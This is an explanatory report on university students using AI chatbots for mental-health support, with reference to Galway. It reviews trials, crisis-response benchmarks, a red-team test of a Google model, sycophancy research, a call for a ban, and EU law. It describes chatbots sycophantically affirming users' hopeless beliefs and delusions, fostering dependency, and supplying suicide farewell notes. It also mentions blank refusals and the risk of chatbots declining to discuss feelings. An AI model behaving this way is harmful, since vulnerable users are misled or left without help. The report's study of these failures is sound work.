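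There are good reasons not to lean on this result. A second depression questionnaire showed no significant benefit from ChatGPT, and neither did the measures of anxiety and well-being. When researchers test four unrelated outcomes, chance alone will produce at least one result as strong as this one (p = 0.02) about 8% of the time:

1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.08

The four outcomes overlap, so the true probability is probably a little lower, but the researchers describe the ChatGPT comparison as exploratory. The comparison group also knew they would get ChatMind after three weeks, so they were in effect on a waiting list.

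Only 62% of the ChatGPT group and 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions. There was no significant difference between the two chatbots, but the trial was planned to detect only a very large effect, so one could still be moderately better than the other.

The participants were 38 years old on average, and the researchers excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment. ChatMind directed users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to national helplines, while the researchers relied on ChatGPT's built-in safeguards. They recorded no safety incidents. The trial suggests that using ChatGPT for a few weeks might ease low mood in adults who are coping reasonably well. Most of the ChatGPT conversations used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

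The results for Therabot and Kai can't fill the gaps, because a trial tests a whole package: the chatbot's instructions, the reminders, the people admitted and the staff who step in when something goes wrong. ChatGPT has different instructions and no therapist on call, and it is open to anyone, including people whom a trial would have excluded for their own safety. Varadarajan and colleagues also point out that people tend to use an app far more in a trial than they would otherwise. A student who uses a proven therapy app only twice therefore shouldn't expect the published benefit.

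### How agreement can deepen a belief

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate the user even when that is unwarranted. It comes partly from training, because companies adjust their models using people's ratings of replies, and people often prefer replies that take their side.

A student who has fallen out with her housemates might tell a chatbot that they all hate her. The chatbot might reply that this must be very painful and that she deserves better friends. The sympathy is reasonable, but the reply also treats her belief as a fact, and the chatbot has no information about the housemates except what she has typed.

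Next she writes that nobody would notice if she left. The model generates each reply from the conversation so far, which now contains her belief and its own agreement with it, so its next reply is more likely to agree too. After forty messages, the idea that she is unwanted has appeared many times, half of them in the chatbot's words. She may take this as a second opinion, although the idea came from her. A friend could interrupt this by mentioning that a housemate had asked where she was. A therapist would acknowledge how much the belief hurts without agreeing that it is true.

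The same process can reinforce a delusion, such as a belief that strangers are sending secret messages. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They cut the transcripts off at 589 points and had current models write the next reply. Every model encouraged delusions and flattered the user less often than the original chatbots had, but none avoided this entirely. Bigger and newer models were not always better. GPT-5.4 supported delusions more often when it was given more of the earlier conversation.

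Some of the apparent improvement comes from how Moore and colleagues chose the conversations. They picked ones that had gone badly, so a fresh attempt was likely to go better even with the same model. Most of the originals came from GPT-4o, and when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same transcripts, it also did much better than before.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, though updated models still showed substantial levels of both. In a test with a simulated delusional user, reported by 404 Media, the models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the chat went on. The newest GPT model at the time and Claude were the safest, and Grok and Gemini did worst.

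### Missed warning signs

A chatbot can't see that a user has stopped washing or has been crying, and people in trouble often don't state their problem outright. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests of six major models by the Seattle company Mpathic. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to questions about suicide but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. GeekWire reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score on suicide risk. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm, but the evaluators thought it wasn't always proactive enough.

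Warning signs may also appear in a request for help with a task. Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), recent models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with a farewell note or a story about suicide even when the user's distress should have been obvious. Some replies urged the user to seek support but still supplied the text, and these would pass a test that only checks for a helpline number.

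The most detailed recent test of crisis responses is by Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, from the US company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each one they also approved a list of things a good reply should do, with a weight for the importance of each. A panel of three AI models then judged whether each reply met each criterion:

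score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If a conversation has three criteria with weights of 20, 10 and 5, a reply that meets the first and last scores 25/35, or 71%. The median model among the 25 tested also scored 71%. The table shows a selection of these models.

| Model | Company | Average score | Replies that met every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 88.4% | 40.4% |
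| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 84.9% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 76.4% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 73.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 71.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 71.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 68.9% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 68.8% | 2.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 41.2% | 0.2% |

Small differences between scores in the table mean little. For example, the test can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol performs better or worse than the two Claude models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models, so these scores are a poor guide for a student choosing a chatbot.

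The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. When models met every criterion for recognising a crisis, they still missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. Rein and colleagues read 200 of these conversations and found that only 5.5% offered no route to human help at all. If that share holds for the rest, models offered no such route in about 2% of the conversations in which they had recognised the crisis. Many of the other replies gave generic advice where the clinicians wanted a specific service or safety step.

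Replies also did not improve when the situation was more urgent. Average scores stayed between 70.0% and 71.9% whether the user was thinking about self-harm, planning it, acting on it or recovering. Conversations about loneliness and isolation scored 68.5%, making them one of the three lowest-scoring kinds. This is relevant to a student population in which more than a quarter often feel lonely.

Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5's rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming agitated and 0.8% when the user was planning suicide. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter behind the blank replies belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people who use Claude's own app may never encounter it.

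DistressBench has other limits that matter in Galway:

- The criteria assume American crisis services. A reply that gives the US number 988 could score well and be no use to a student in Ireland.
- Longer replies tend to score higher. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, and it dropped from first to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. A person in crisis may not read 747 words.
- The scores are only weakly related to whether clinicians would have been happy to send the reply.
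- The users were fictional, and no conversation in the main test had more than five user messages.

The researchers accessed the models through a technical interface, not the apps that students use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the two, so results may differ in everyday use.

To study longer conversations, Rein and colleagues added 20 transcripts of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, misbehave. The testers succeeded in 18. The most common fault was sycophancy, which appeared in 15 transcripts, and the chatbot fostered emotional dependency in ten. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, these figures don't show how often the model fails ordinary users. They do show that a model can handle a short conversation acceptably and still go wrong in a long one.

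### What the companies report

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was over a million people.

If the Galway figure is right, about 12,000 students there use AI for mental health support. At a rate of 0.15%, about 18 of them would have such a conversation in a given week. The number could be higher, because people who go to a chatbot for support are more likely to be in trouble than its average user, or lower, because most of the 12,000 may not use one every week. The 0.15% estimate is more than a year old and depends on OpenAI's own method of detecting distress, so this calculation gives only a rough sense of scale.

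The companies describe their safeguards in fairly general terms. Anthropic told Axios that it uses expert-informed training and classifiers, programs that scan a conversation for signs of crisis and bring up sources of support. OpenAI said it works with clinicians to strengthen its safeguards, and Google said Gemini continues to improve. OpenAI and Anthropic also scanned users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, which made its simulated users more realistic. Sharing these patterns is more useful than a general assurance, because outsiders who test a model can't see how people really talk to it.

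Even if a classifier works perfectly and puts a phone number on the screen, the student still has to call. With Kai, the alert goes to a person whose job is to respond.

### Growing reliance

Reliance could develop gradually. A student feels anxious, opens a chatbot and feels better within minutes, so she does the same the next time. Ringing her sister takes more effort and might go badly, so she does it less often. After a term of this, she has had less practice asking people for help and her friends know less about how she is, so the chatbot may by then be the easiest place to turn.

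There is little evidence that using chatbots harms people's relationships. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found no significant change in people's relationships after three weeks. After one and two weeks, the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others than the people who played word games. The study doesn't show whether chatting encouraged them to be sociable or left them wanting human company. Three weeks is also short compared with a college year, and the researchers told participants to use the chatbot every day, whereas a student who comes to rely on one does so by choice.

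In the same October 2025 estimates, OpenAI said about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This suggests that strong attachment is rare among users overall, though it may be more common among lonely users.

### What spunout.ie has noticed

On 22 October 2026, Casey reported a rise in the number of distressed young people whom chatbots refer to spunout.ie's text service. This rise has at least two possible interpretations.

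Staff at the service say they need longer to calm young people down, and one possible explanation is that chatbots make distress worse. A young person might spend hours with a sycophantic chatbot that agrees things are hopeless, and contact the service only when she is desperate.

The other possible explanation is that chatbots are rightly giving the crisis number to the people who most need it. Suppose that 100 young people tell a chatbot they are upset, and it gives the number only to the ten who mention suicide. All ten would be in severe distress when they texted the crisis service, even if the chatbot had not changed anyone's mood. They would seem worse off than people who got the number from a poster in the students' union, because a poster reaches everyone who walks past. Some of the ten might never have contacted a human service otherwise.

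The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the pattern. Rein and colleagues read 200 DistressBench conversations in which the models had fallen short, and 77% still included a crisis line or an emergency service. As more young people use chatbots, more will reach the service through them, even if the chatbots don't affect how they feel. But both explanations could be true for different people, and either way the service has more work to do. It could learn more by asking people, if they are well enough to answer, how they felt before they opened the chatbot and whether they would have texted without it.

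### What psychologists see

The American Psychological Association (APA) surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in the US in April 2026, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). Liang (2026), in *Can AI be your therapist?*, an article for the University of Calgary's student newspaper, gives the main results:

- 77% had spoken with patients who used AI for mental health support, diagnosis or conversation
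- 39% had patients who used it to diagnose themselves
- 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional
- 97% said chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs
- 94% said current chatbots cannot treat mental health conditions with enough nuance
- 89% worried that chatbots could inadvertently encourage self-harm

The first three figures are shares of psychologists, and it would be easy to misread them as shares of patients. A psychologist with 30 patients needs only one of them to mention AI to be counted. If each patient had a 5% chance of bringing it up, independently of the others, the share of psychologists who had heard about it would be:

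1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

So 77% of psychologists is compatible with only about one patient in 20.

The last three figures are opinions about what could happen. Nearly all psychologists agree that a chatbot might reinforce a delusion, but the survey doesn't show how often they have seen it. Psychologists also have a professional interest in the answer, and they mostly meet people who are already getting human help. Their worries fit the test results on sycophancy, which gives them more weight than the percentages alone would.

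Lisa Molloy, who heads the Irish Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, has similar concerns. She told Newstalk that AI can be useful for information and for pointing people to services, but that the association has heard "horrendous stories" about vulnerable people who followed a chatbot's advice. Wilson gives no number of cases, so the stories are a reason to investigate but can't show how common such harm is.

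Molloy also said there is no evidence that AI can replicate the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between a client and a therapist, but there is some evidence for purpose-built chatbots. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy rate theirs with a therapist, and in the Israeli trial, students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai tended to improve more. However, these ratings measure only how the user feels. A person can feel understood by a chatbot that has just missed a warning sign, and a strong bond with a chatbot that agrees with everything could do harm.

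### Lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and in August 2025 his family sued OpenAI for wrongful death (Fortune, 2025). A year later, OpenAI, Google and other companies were facing several lawsuits over people who died by suicide after discussing it with AI systems, and Florida had filed its own case against OpenAI. The claim that a chatbot contributed to a death remains an allegation unless a court upholds it. Such cases can show how a company's safeguards worked in a particular conversation, but not how often chatbots cause harm, because people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

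## What students, universities and regulators can do

A chatbot is least risky when a wrong answer would do little damage, or when the chat prepares a student to talk to someone. Harvard GSAS's *The Therapist in Your Pocket* describes the second use as treating AI as "a bridge, not a destination". The University of Edinburgh's June 2026 guidance suggests using a chatbot to keep a record of moods for a counsellor, to work out what to say in an appointment, or to practise skills such as assertiveness. In one of its sample prompts, a student asks how to tell a lecturer about anxiety, and requests talking points and a suitable time and place. That chat has a natural end, after which the student talks to the lecturer.

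Asking a chatbot for a diagnosis is riskier. Edinburgh warns that chatbots currently over-diagnose, so a student who describes a bad fortnight might conclude that she has a disorder. She could instead ask for help turning her notes into a list of symptoms to take to a GP.

Asking a chatbot who was right in a quarrel is also unwise, since it has only the user's account and tends to agree with the user. Asking how the other person might describe the quarrel can help a little, but the answer will be a guess.

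### When to talk to a person

Chatting to ChatGPT at 3am now and then is no cause for alarm. The advice from Harvard GSAS and Edinburgh points to these reasons to contact a friend, a GP or a counsellor:

- the distress is severe or getting worse
- the student regularly goes to the chatbot instead of people, especially about hard subjects
- the chats are soothing, but the problem stays the same
- the student feels dependent on the chatbot, or pays for one she can't afford
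- its advice seems harmful or upsets her

A student who is thinking about suicide or self-harm should contact a person straight away. These are the main options in Galway:

- **999 or 112** for the emergency services, if anyone's life is in danger
- **text "Galway" to 50808**, free, day or night
- **116 123** for the Samaritans
- **1800 247 247** for Pieta, the suicide prevention charity
- the university's counselling service, for a same-day appointment during office hours

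The text number and the two charity helplines come from the counselling service's page, and the text service was running in late October 2026, when Casey reported on it. Numbers change, so anyone reprinting this list should check it with each service first. Students would benefit from saving the numbers in their phones now, because a chatbot may offer an American number, and a person in crisis shouldn't have to work out which one is right.

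### What to leave out and what to check

Chats with a general-purpose chatbot are not confidential in the way a counselling session is, and the company that runs it may use them to train later models. Students should leave out their full name, student number and address, and should not upload medical letters. They should also refer to other people without naming them, for example as "my housemate".

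Edinburgh also tells students that the more information they put in a request, the better the answer, which can conflict with its advice on privacy. A reasonable compromise is to describe the situation in detail but leave out anything that identifies the people in it.

Edinburgh suggests reducing errors by adding a rule such as "Only include information approved by the NHS", but admits that mistakes are still possible. An Irish student might name the HSE instead. The chatbot could still attribute bad advice to the HSE, so she needs to find the advice on the HSE's website herself. Before changing a dose of medication, she should ask a pharmacist or GP, whatever the chatbot's answer.

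A link from a chatbot is little evidence that a website is trustworthy. *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister as AI chatbots refer women* (Moore, 2026) describes an AlgorithmWatch investigation into what chatbots in Europe tell people who ask about abortion or unintended pregnancy. At least one query in four produced a link to an anti-abortion website. Students should check who runs a site before trusting it, particularly if it offers counselling.

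Edinburgh shares a checklist from Mental Health UK for choosing a chatbot. It covers whether clinicians have tested the product, whether testing continues, whether people with mental health problems helped to develop it, and whether its data policy is easy to find. Purpose-built chatbots are more likely to pass, but passing doesn't mean that a product works, as Wysa's disappointing trial in London suggests.

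### Four options for a university

A university can issue guidance, train staff to ask about AI, offer students a vetted chatbot, or pay for more counsellors. It is not known whether the University of Galway has done any of these in response to students' use of AI.

Publishing **guidance** on using AI for emotional support is the cheapest step a university can take. Wonkhe's *The AI guidance gap is a mental health problem* reports that 57% of UK university mental health advisers said their university had an AI policy or guidance for students, and 29% weren't sure. Most of those policies probably deal with coursework, so fewer universities are likely to cover emotional support. Where advisers don't know whether guidance exists, few students are likely to be reading it.

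Some people want universities to do more than publish a web page. Times Higher Education's *Universities must respond to students’ emotional reliance on AI* calls for teaching "relational literacy", which would help students notice the expectations and vulnerabilities they bring to a chatbot. That sounds worthwhile, but a student can understand that chatbots tend to agree with their users and still find the agreement comforting.

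**Training staff** would reach fewer students but could reach the ones who need it. Edinburgh tells its support staff not to suggest that a student stop using AI immediately, but to consider why the student prefers it, explain the risks kindly, and suggest human or better-tested support alongside it. This seems right, because a student who feels told off may stop mentioning the chatbot. *Chatbots and student wellbeing* (2026), from Jisc, the UK's digital agency for education, recommends training personal tutors as well, to respond without dismissing the student's experience or endorsing unsafe use.

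A tutor could say, "Some students talk things over with ChatGPT. Have you tried that?" Many of Cibyl's respondents were embarrassed about their AI use, so a matter-of-fact question might come as a relief. Galway's counselling service could also ask about chatbot use on its registration forms. Within a year it would know how many of its clients use chatbots, though not how many other students do. There seems to be no published study of whether asking leads to better outcomes.

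**A vetted chatbot** would be available when the counselling office is closed. Bentley University in the US ran one of the first university pilots of a generative AI mental health chatbot. Peter Forkner, then director of its counselling centre, oversaw the pilot, but Harvard GSAS's account of his work doesn't give the pilot's results. Harvard's own telehealth provider, TimelyCare, has been introducing a chatbot called TimelyPulse, which can refer students back to the university's counsellors.

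Golden, a psychologist at Wayhaven, which has a product in this market, describes the need as late-night anxiety and weekend distress outside counselling hours. That description is fair, but it also promotes the company's product. A university would need evidence for the particular product it is considering, since Kai's good results with Israeli students are little evidence that a competitor works. It should also ask who receives an alert when a student is in danger, and whether that person works at 3am Irish time. The product might become unavailable, as Ash did, and its users would have to find something else. Students who already have ChatGPT open for an essay may never download the approved alternative.

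A more modest version would keep the chatbot away from therapy. Times Higher Education's *AI should support student services, not impersonate them* recommends guard rails that limit what a system can do, say and imply. Galway's information chatbot, Cara, is already close to this.

**More counsellors** would give students the best-established kind of help, at the highest price. Suppose that a full-time counsellor offers 20 sessions a week for 30 weeks:

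20 × 30 = 600 sessions

At four sessions per student, one counsellor can see 150 students a year. About 6,600 Galway students may have frequent difficulties and not see a campus counsellor, so reaching them all would take 44 more counsellors. Many of those students get help elsewhere or don't want counselling, so the need is smaller. But even five new counsellors could see 750 students, and the university can't count on outside services to take the rest. Referrals to the youth charity Jigsaw have risen by almost 40%, according to The Irish Times' *Youth mental health charity sees almost 40% rise in referrals* (2026).

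Guidance and staff training make sense whether 25% or 60% of students use AI for support. But the value of a chatbot depends on what students want from one and when, which the Galway headline finding doesn't show. The university should find that out before it signs a contract. HEPI has also called for research into students' use of AI for companionship, advice or support, and its *AI, assessment and belonging* (2026) singles out that recommendation as important.

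### Would a friendlier campus help?

In the same month as SIN's report, Kieran Phelan, a geographer and senior tutor at the University of Nottingham, argued that universities should look at themselves before they look at the technology. In HEPI's *When students turn to AI for wellbeing support* (2026), he starts from demand. The number of students with mental health conditions has almost quadrupled in a decade, he writes, and support services can't keep up. (Some of that rise may come from students being readier to disclose a condition.)

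Campuses have become lonelier, and Phelan concludes in his title that universities "must rediscover how to be human". He blames the loneliness on recorded lectures, anonymous mass teaching and the loss of places to spend time together. Students who can't get help from the university turn to social media, online communities and now chatbots.

More places to meet and smaller classes would be good for students regardless of the effect on chatbot use, which might be small. Students who use AI for everything else are likely to try it for support too, and some would rather not burden the friends they have.

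Rebuilding campus life would also take years, and in the meantime a university can make students' current use of chatbots safer. Phelan doesn't seem to disagree, since in *Higher education needs a plan in place for student “pastoral” use* he wants universities to start thinking about the risks. His argument works best as a warning about budgets. If a university bought a chatbot and then cut counselling hours because students had somewhere else to go, it would worsen the problem he describes.

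### The call for a ban

On 26 March 2026, three Irish professional bodies called for an immediate ban on AI "therapy": the College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, the Irish Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (IACP) and the Psychological Society of Ireland (PSI). Together they represent 14,300 mental health professionals, and they wrote to Mary Butler, the minister for mental health, to ask for legislation. College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, IACP and PSI's *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI ‘therapy’* (2026) gives four main reasons:

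- An AI "therapist" has no legal or ethical duty to alert anyone to a risk, and no ability to do so.
- It may confirm or elaborate on the beliefs of someone with delusions or paranoia.
- Its users have no training in what good therapy looks like, so they can't tell when it is going wrong.
- Relying on it can deepen dependence on artificial company and crowd out real relationships.

Tests of current models provide good support for the point about delusions, but the evidence on dependence is much thinner. The claim about alerts is correct that there is no legal duty to send them, but too sweeping about whether AI tools can, since Kai can alert a human team.

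In *Legislation Required to Prohibit Artificial Intelligence (AI) Therapy* (2026), the College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, IACP and PSI object to autonomous AI systems replacing human therapists in counselling and psychotherapy for the public. Their request is narrower than the word "ban" suggests, because they accept AI for information and signposting, for paperwork, and as a simulated client for trainee therapists, as well as "approved/regulated psychotherapeutic tools". Yet they also say in the same document that AI cannot replace or "augment" trained therapists, which is hard to reconcile with approving such tools.

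The document also does not define AI therapy. It would clearly cover an app that advertises an "AI therapist", but it is much less clear how it would apply to a student who tells ChatGPT about a break-up, which is probably closer to what most of the 60% were doing.

Lorcan Martin, the president of the College of Psychiatrists, has made a more moderate case. In the joint statement he asked Ireland to prohibit "unregulated" AI therapy and to set clinical standards for AI tools. That week he told the college's conference in Galway that the college did not oppose "appropriately developed and regulated technology", Mulholland reported in *Reflections on the latest developments in psychiatry*. Read that way, the three bodies' position is close to that of people who want regulated access.

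The Irish government doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. In a parliamentary question, Deputy Liam Quaide asked the health minister about plans for a ban (HSE, *Question from Deputy Liam Quaide*, 2026). The AI Bill that followed in July creates an AI Office of Ireland to oversee enforcement of EU rules. The minister responsible said the bill "neither adds to nor alters" companies' duties under EU law (Anglo Celt, *Government introduces AI Bill*, 2026).

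A separate bill from Malcolm Byrne, a Fianna Fáil member of parliament, would keep children under 16 from using AI companion services (Finnerty, 2026, *Fianna Fáil TD launches bill to prevent under-16s from talking to AI*). It would affect almost no university students.

### The case for regulated access

A ban might remove the wrong products. Companies would have to withdraw chatbots they call therapists, including any they had paid to test in clinical trials, while students could still use ChatGPT. General-purpose chatbots are already more popular. Some Ash users moved to them after Ash left the market, though these cases don't show how common such moves are.

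According to the Munich research institute IEAI, Illinois and Nevada have fully banned AI therapy, and Utah has strongly restricted it. The institute warns that bans risk unintended consequences across a whole population. Comparing these states in a few years might show whether people there saw human therapists, used ChatGPT or got no support.

Researchers in Dresden want regulators to treat chatbots with therapy-like functions as medical devices. Under their proposals, described in Healthcare in Europe's *AI chatbots for mental health*, a general-purpose chatbot that is not an approved device would have to make clear that it is not an approved mental health tool, never pose as a therapist, give only basic non-medical information, and direct people to professional help when they need it. The researchers also want risk assessments before a product goes on sale and free tools that let outsiders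 test it continuously.

Companies that feared breaking these rules might make their chatbots refuse to discuss feelings at all. That would be a nuisance for a student with exam nerves, but it could be dangerous for someone who has told nobody else about her suicidal thoughts. Regulators would therefore have to test what a chatbot does after it recognises distress, and penalise abandoning the user as well as encouraging harm.

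Regulated access looks like the better policy, provided regulators enforce it. It keeps tested products available and puts duties on the companies whose chatbots people actually use. The professional bodies could reasonably reply that "regulated" means little today, because a company can avoid medical rules by describing its product carefully.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI companies, while its Medical Device Regulation covers products with a medical purpose. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the non-profit Future of Life Institute on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains how the two laws together apply to AI used for emotional support. In July 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed some of the AI Act's deadlines.

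| Legal category | When a chatbot belongs to it | Main duties | Date they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | It answers on any subject | Make clear to users that it is AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Medical device | Its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or manage an illness | Meet medical device safety rules | Already in force |
| High-risk AI system | It is a medical device that needs an outside assessment | Manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

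Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives another postponed date, 2 December 2027, for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. This date would matter to a university that used AI to select applicants, but a therapy chatbot that counts as a medical device falls under the 2028 date.

For general-purpose chatbots, the duty to tell users they are talking to AI does little on its own, because anyone who opens ChatGPT already knows it is AI. The European Commission's guidelines add that people who are distressed or becoming attached to the chatbot may need repeated reminders.

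A ban in the AI Act could matter more. Since February 2025, it has prohibited systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation and distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company can break it without meaning to. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. It is uncertain whether the ban covers ordinary sycophancy, since a regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability.

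Since August 2025, the companies behind the most powerful models have also had to assess and reduce large-scale risks, which may include risks to public mental health, and report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's mental health.

Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. An app sold for managing depression is a device, but an app with the same mood diary and exercises is not if it is sold for "wellbeing". Regulators can look at advertising as well as instructions, so a general-purpose chatbot could become a device if its maker promoted it for treating depression. *AI Companions for Mental Health* (2026), a law article, argues that classification should depend on what a product does in practice. The Commission seems to be keeping the existing approach, because its draft guidelines on high-risk AI say that intended purpose "plays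 an important role" (RAPS, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*).

A medical chatbot is also a high-risk AI system if an outside body must assess it before it goes on sale. In the University Observer article *Do You Think You Should See a Therapist?*, Lublinski writes that health chatbots are subject to high-risk duties and general-purpose models are not. That is broadly right, but it omits the wellbeing apps that also avoid those duties. The postponement to 2028 doesn't suspend the medical device rules, so it doesn't allow a company to sell an unassessed depression app.

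The European Commission, rather than an Irish regulator, will supervise the best-known chatbots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) generally gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility when the same company makes both the chatbot and the model behind it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If an Irish regulator asks the AI Office to act, the Office has four months to say whether it will. It can fine companies and charge them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. EU law may also limit an Irish ban, because the AI Act sets common rules for the single market. A law on who may call themselves a therapist would probably carry less legal risk than one that removed a chatbot from sale.

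### Health information and data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to information about a person's health, including mental health. A company can't use this information unless a specific exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A message like "I've been having panic attacks", typed into an account in a student's own name, is almost certainly health data.

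It is harder to say which exception covers a chatbot that wasn't built for health. When a student accepts the terms of service on opening an account, she does not clearly give explicit consent to the use of whatever she confides a year later. The Digital Omnibus has also widened one exception, so that companies may use sensitive data, with safeguards, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias in their AI systems.

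Students in Galway can ask a chatbot company for a copy of their data, ask it to delete the data, and complain to Ireland's Data Protection Commission if the company refuses without good reason. These rights don't amount to a therapist's duty of confidentiality, and a court may still be able to order a company to hand over chats.

A university that offered its own chatbot would take on many of these duties. It would need a legal basis for handling health data and a contract that restricts what the supplier does with it, and it would almost certainly have to assess the privacy risks before launch. It should also tell students plainly whether a counsellor, a tutor or anyone else on campus can read what they type, because students who suspect that a tutor might see it will go back to ChatGPT.
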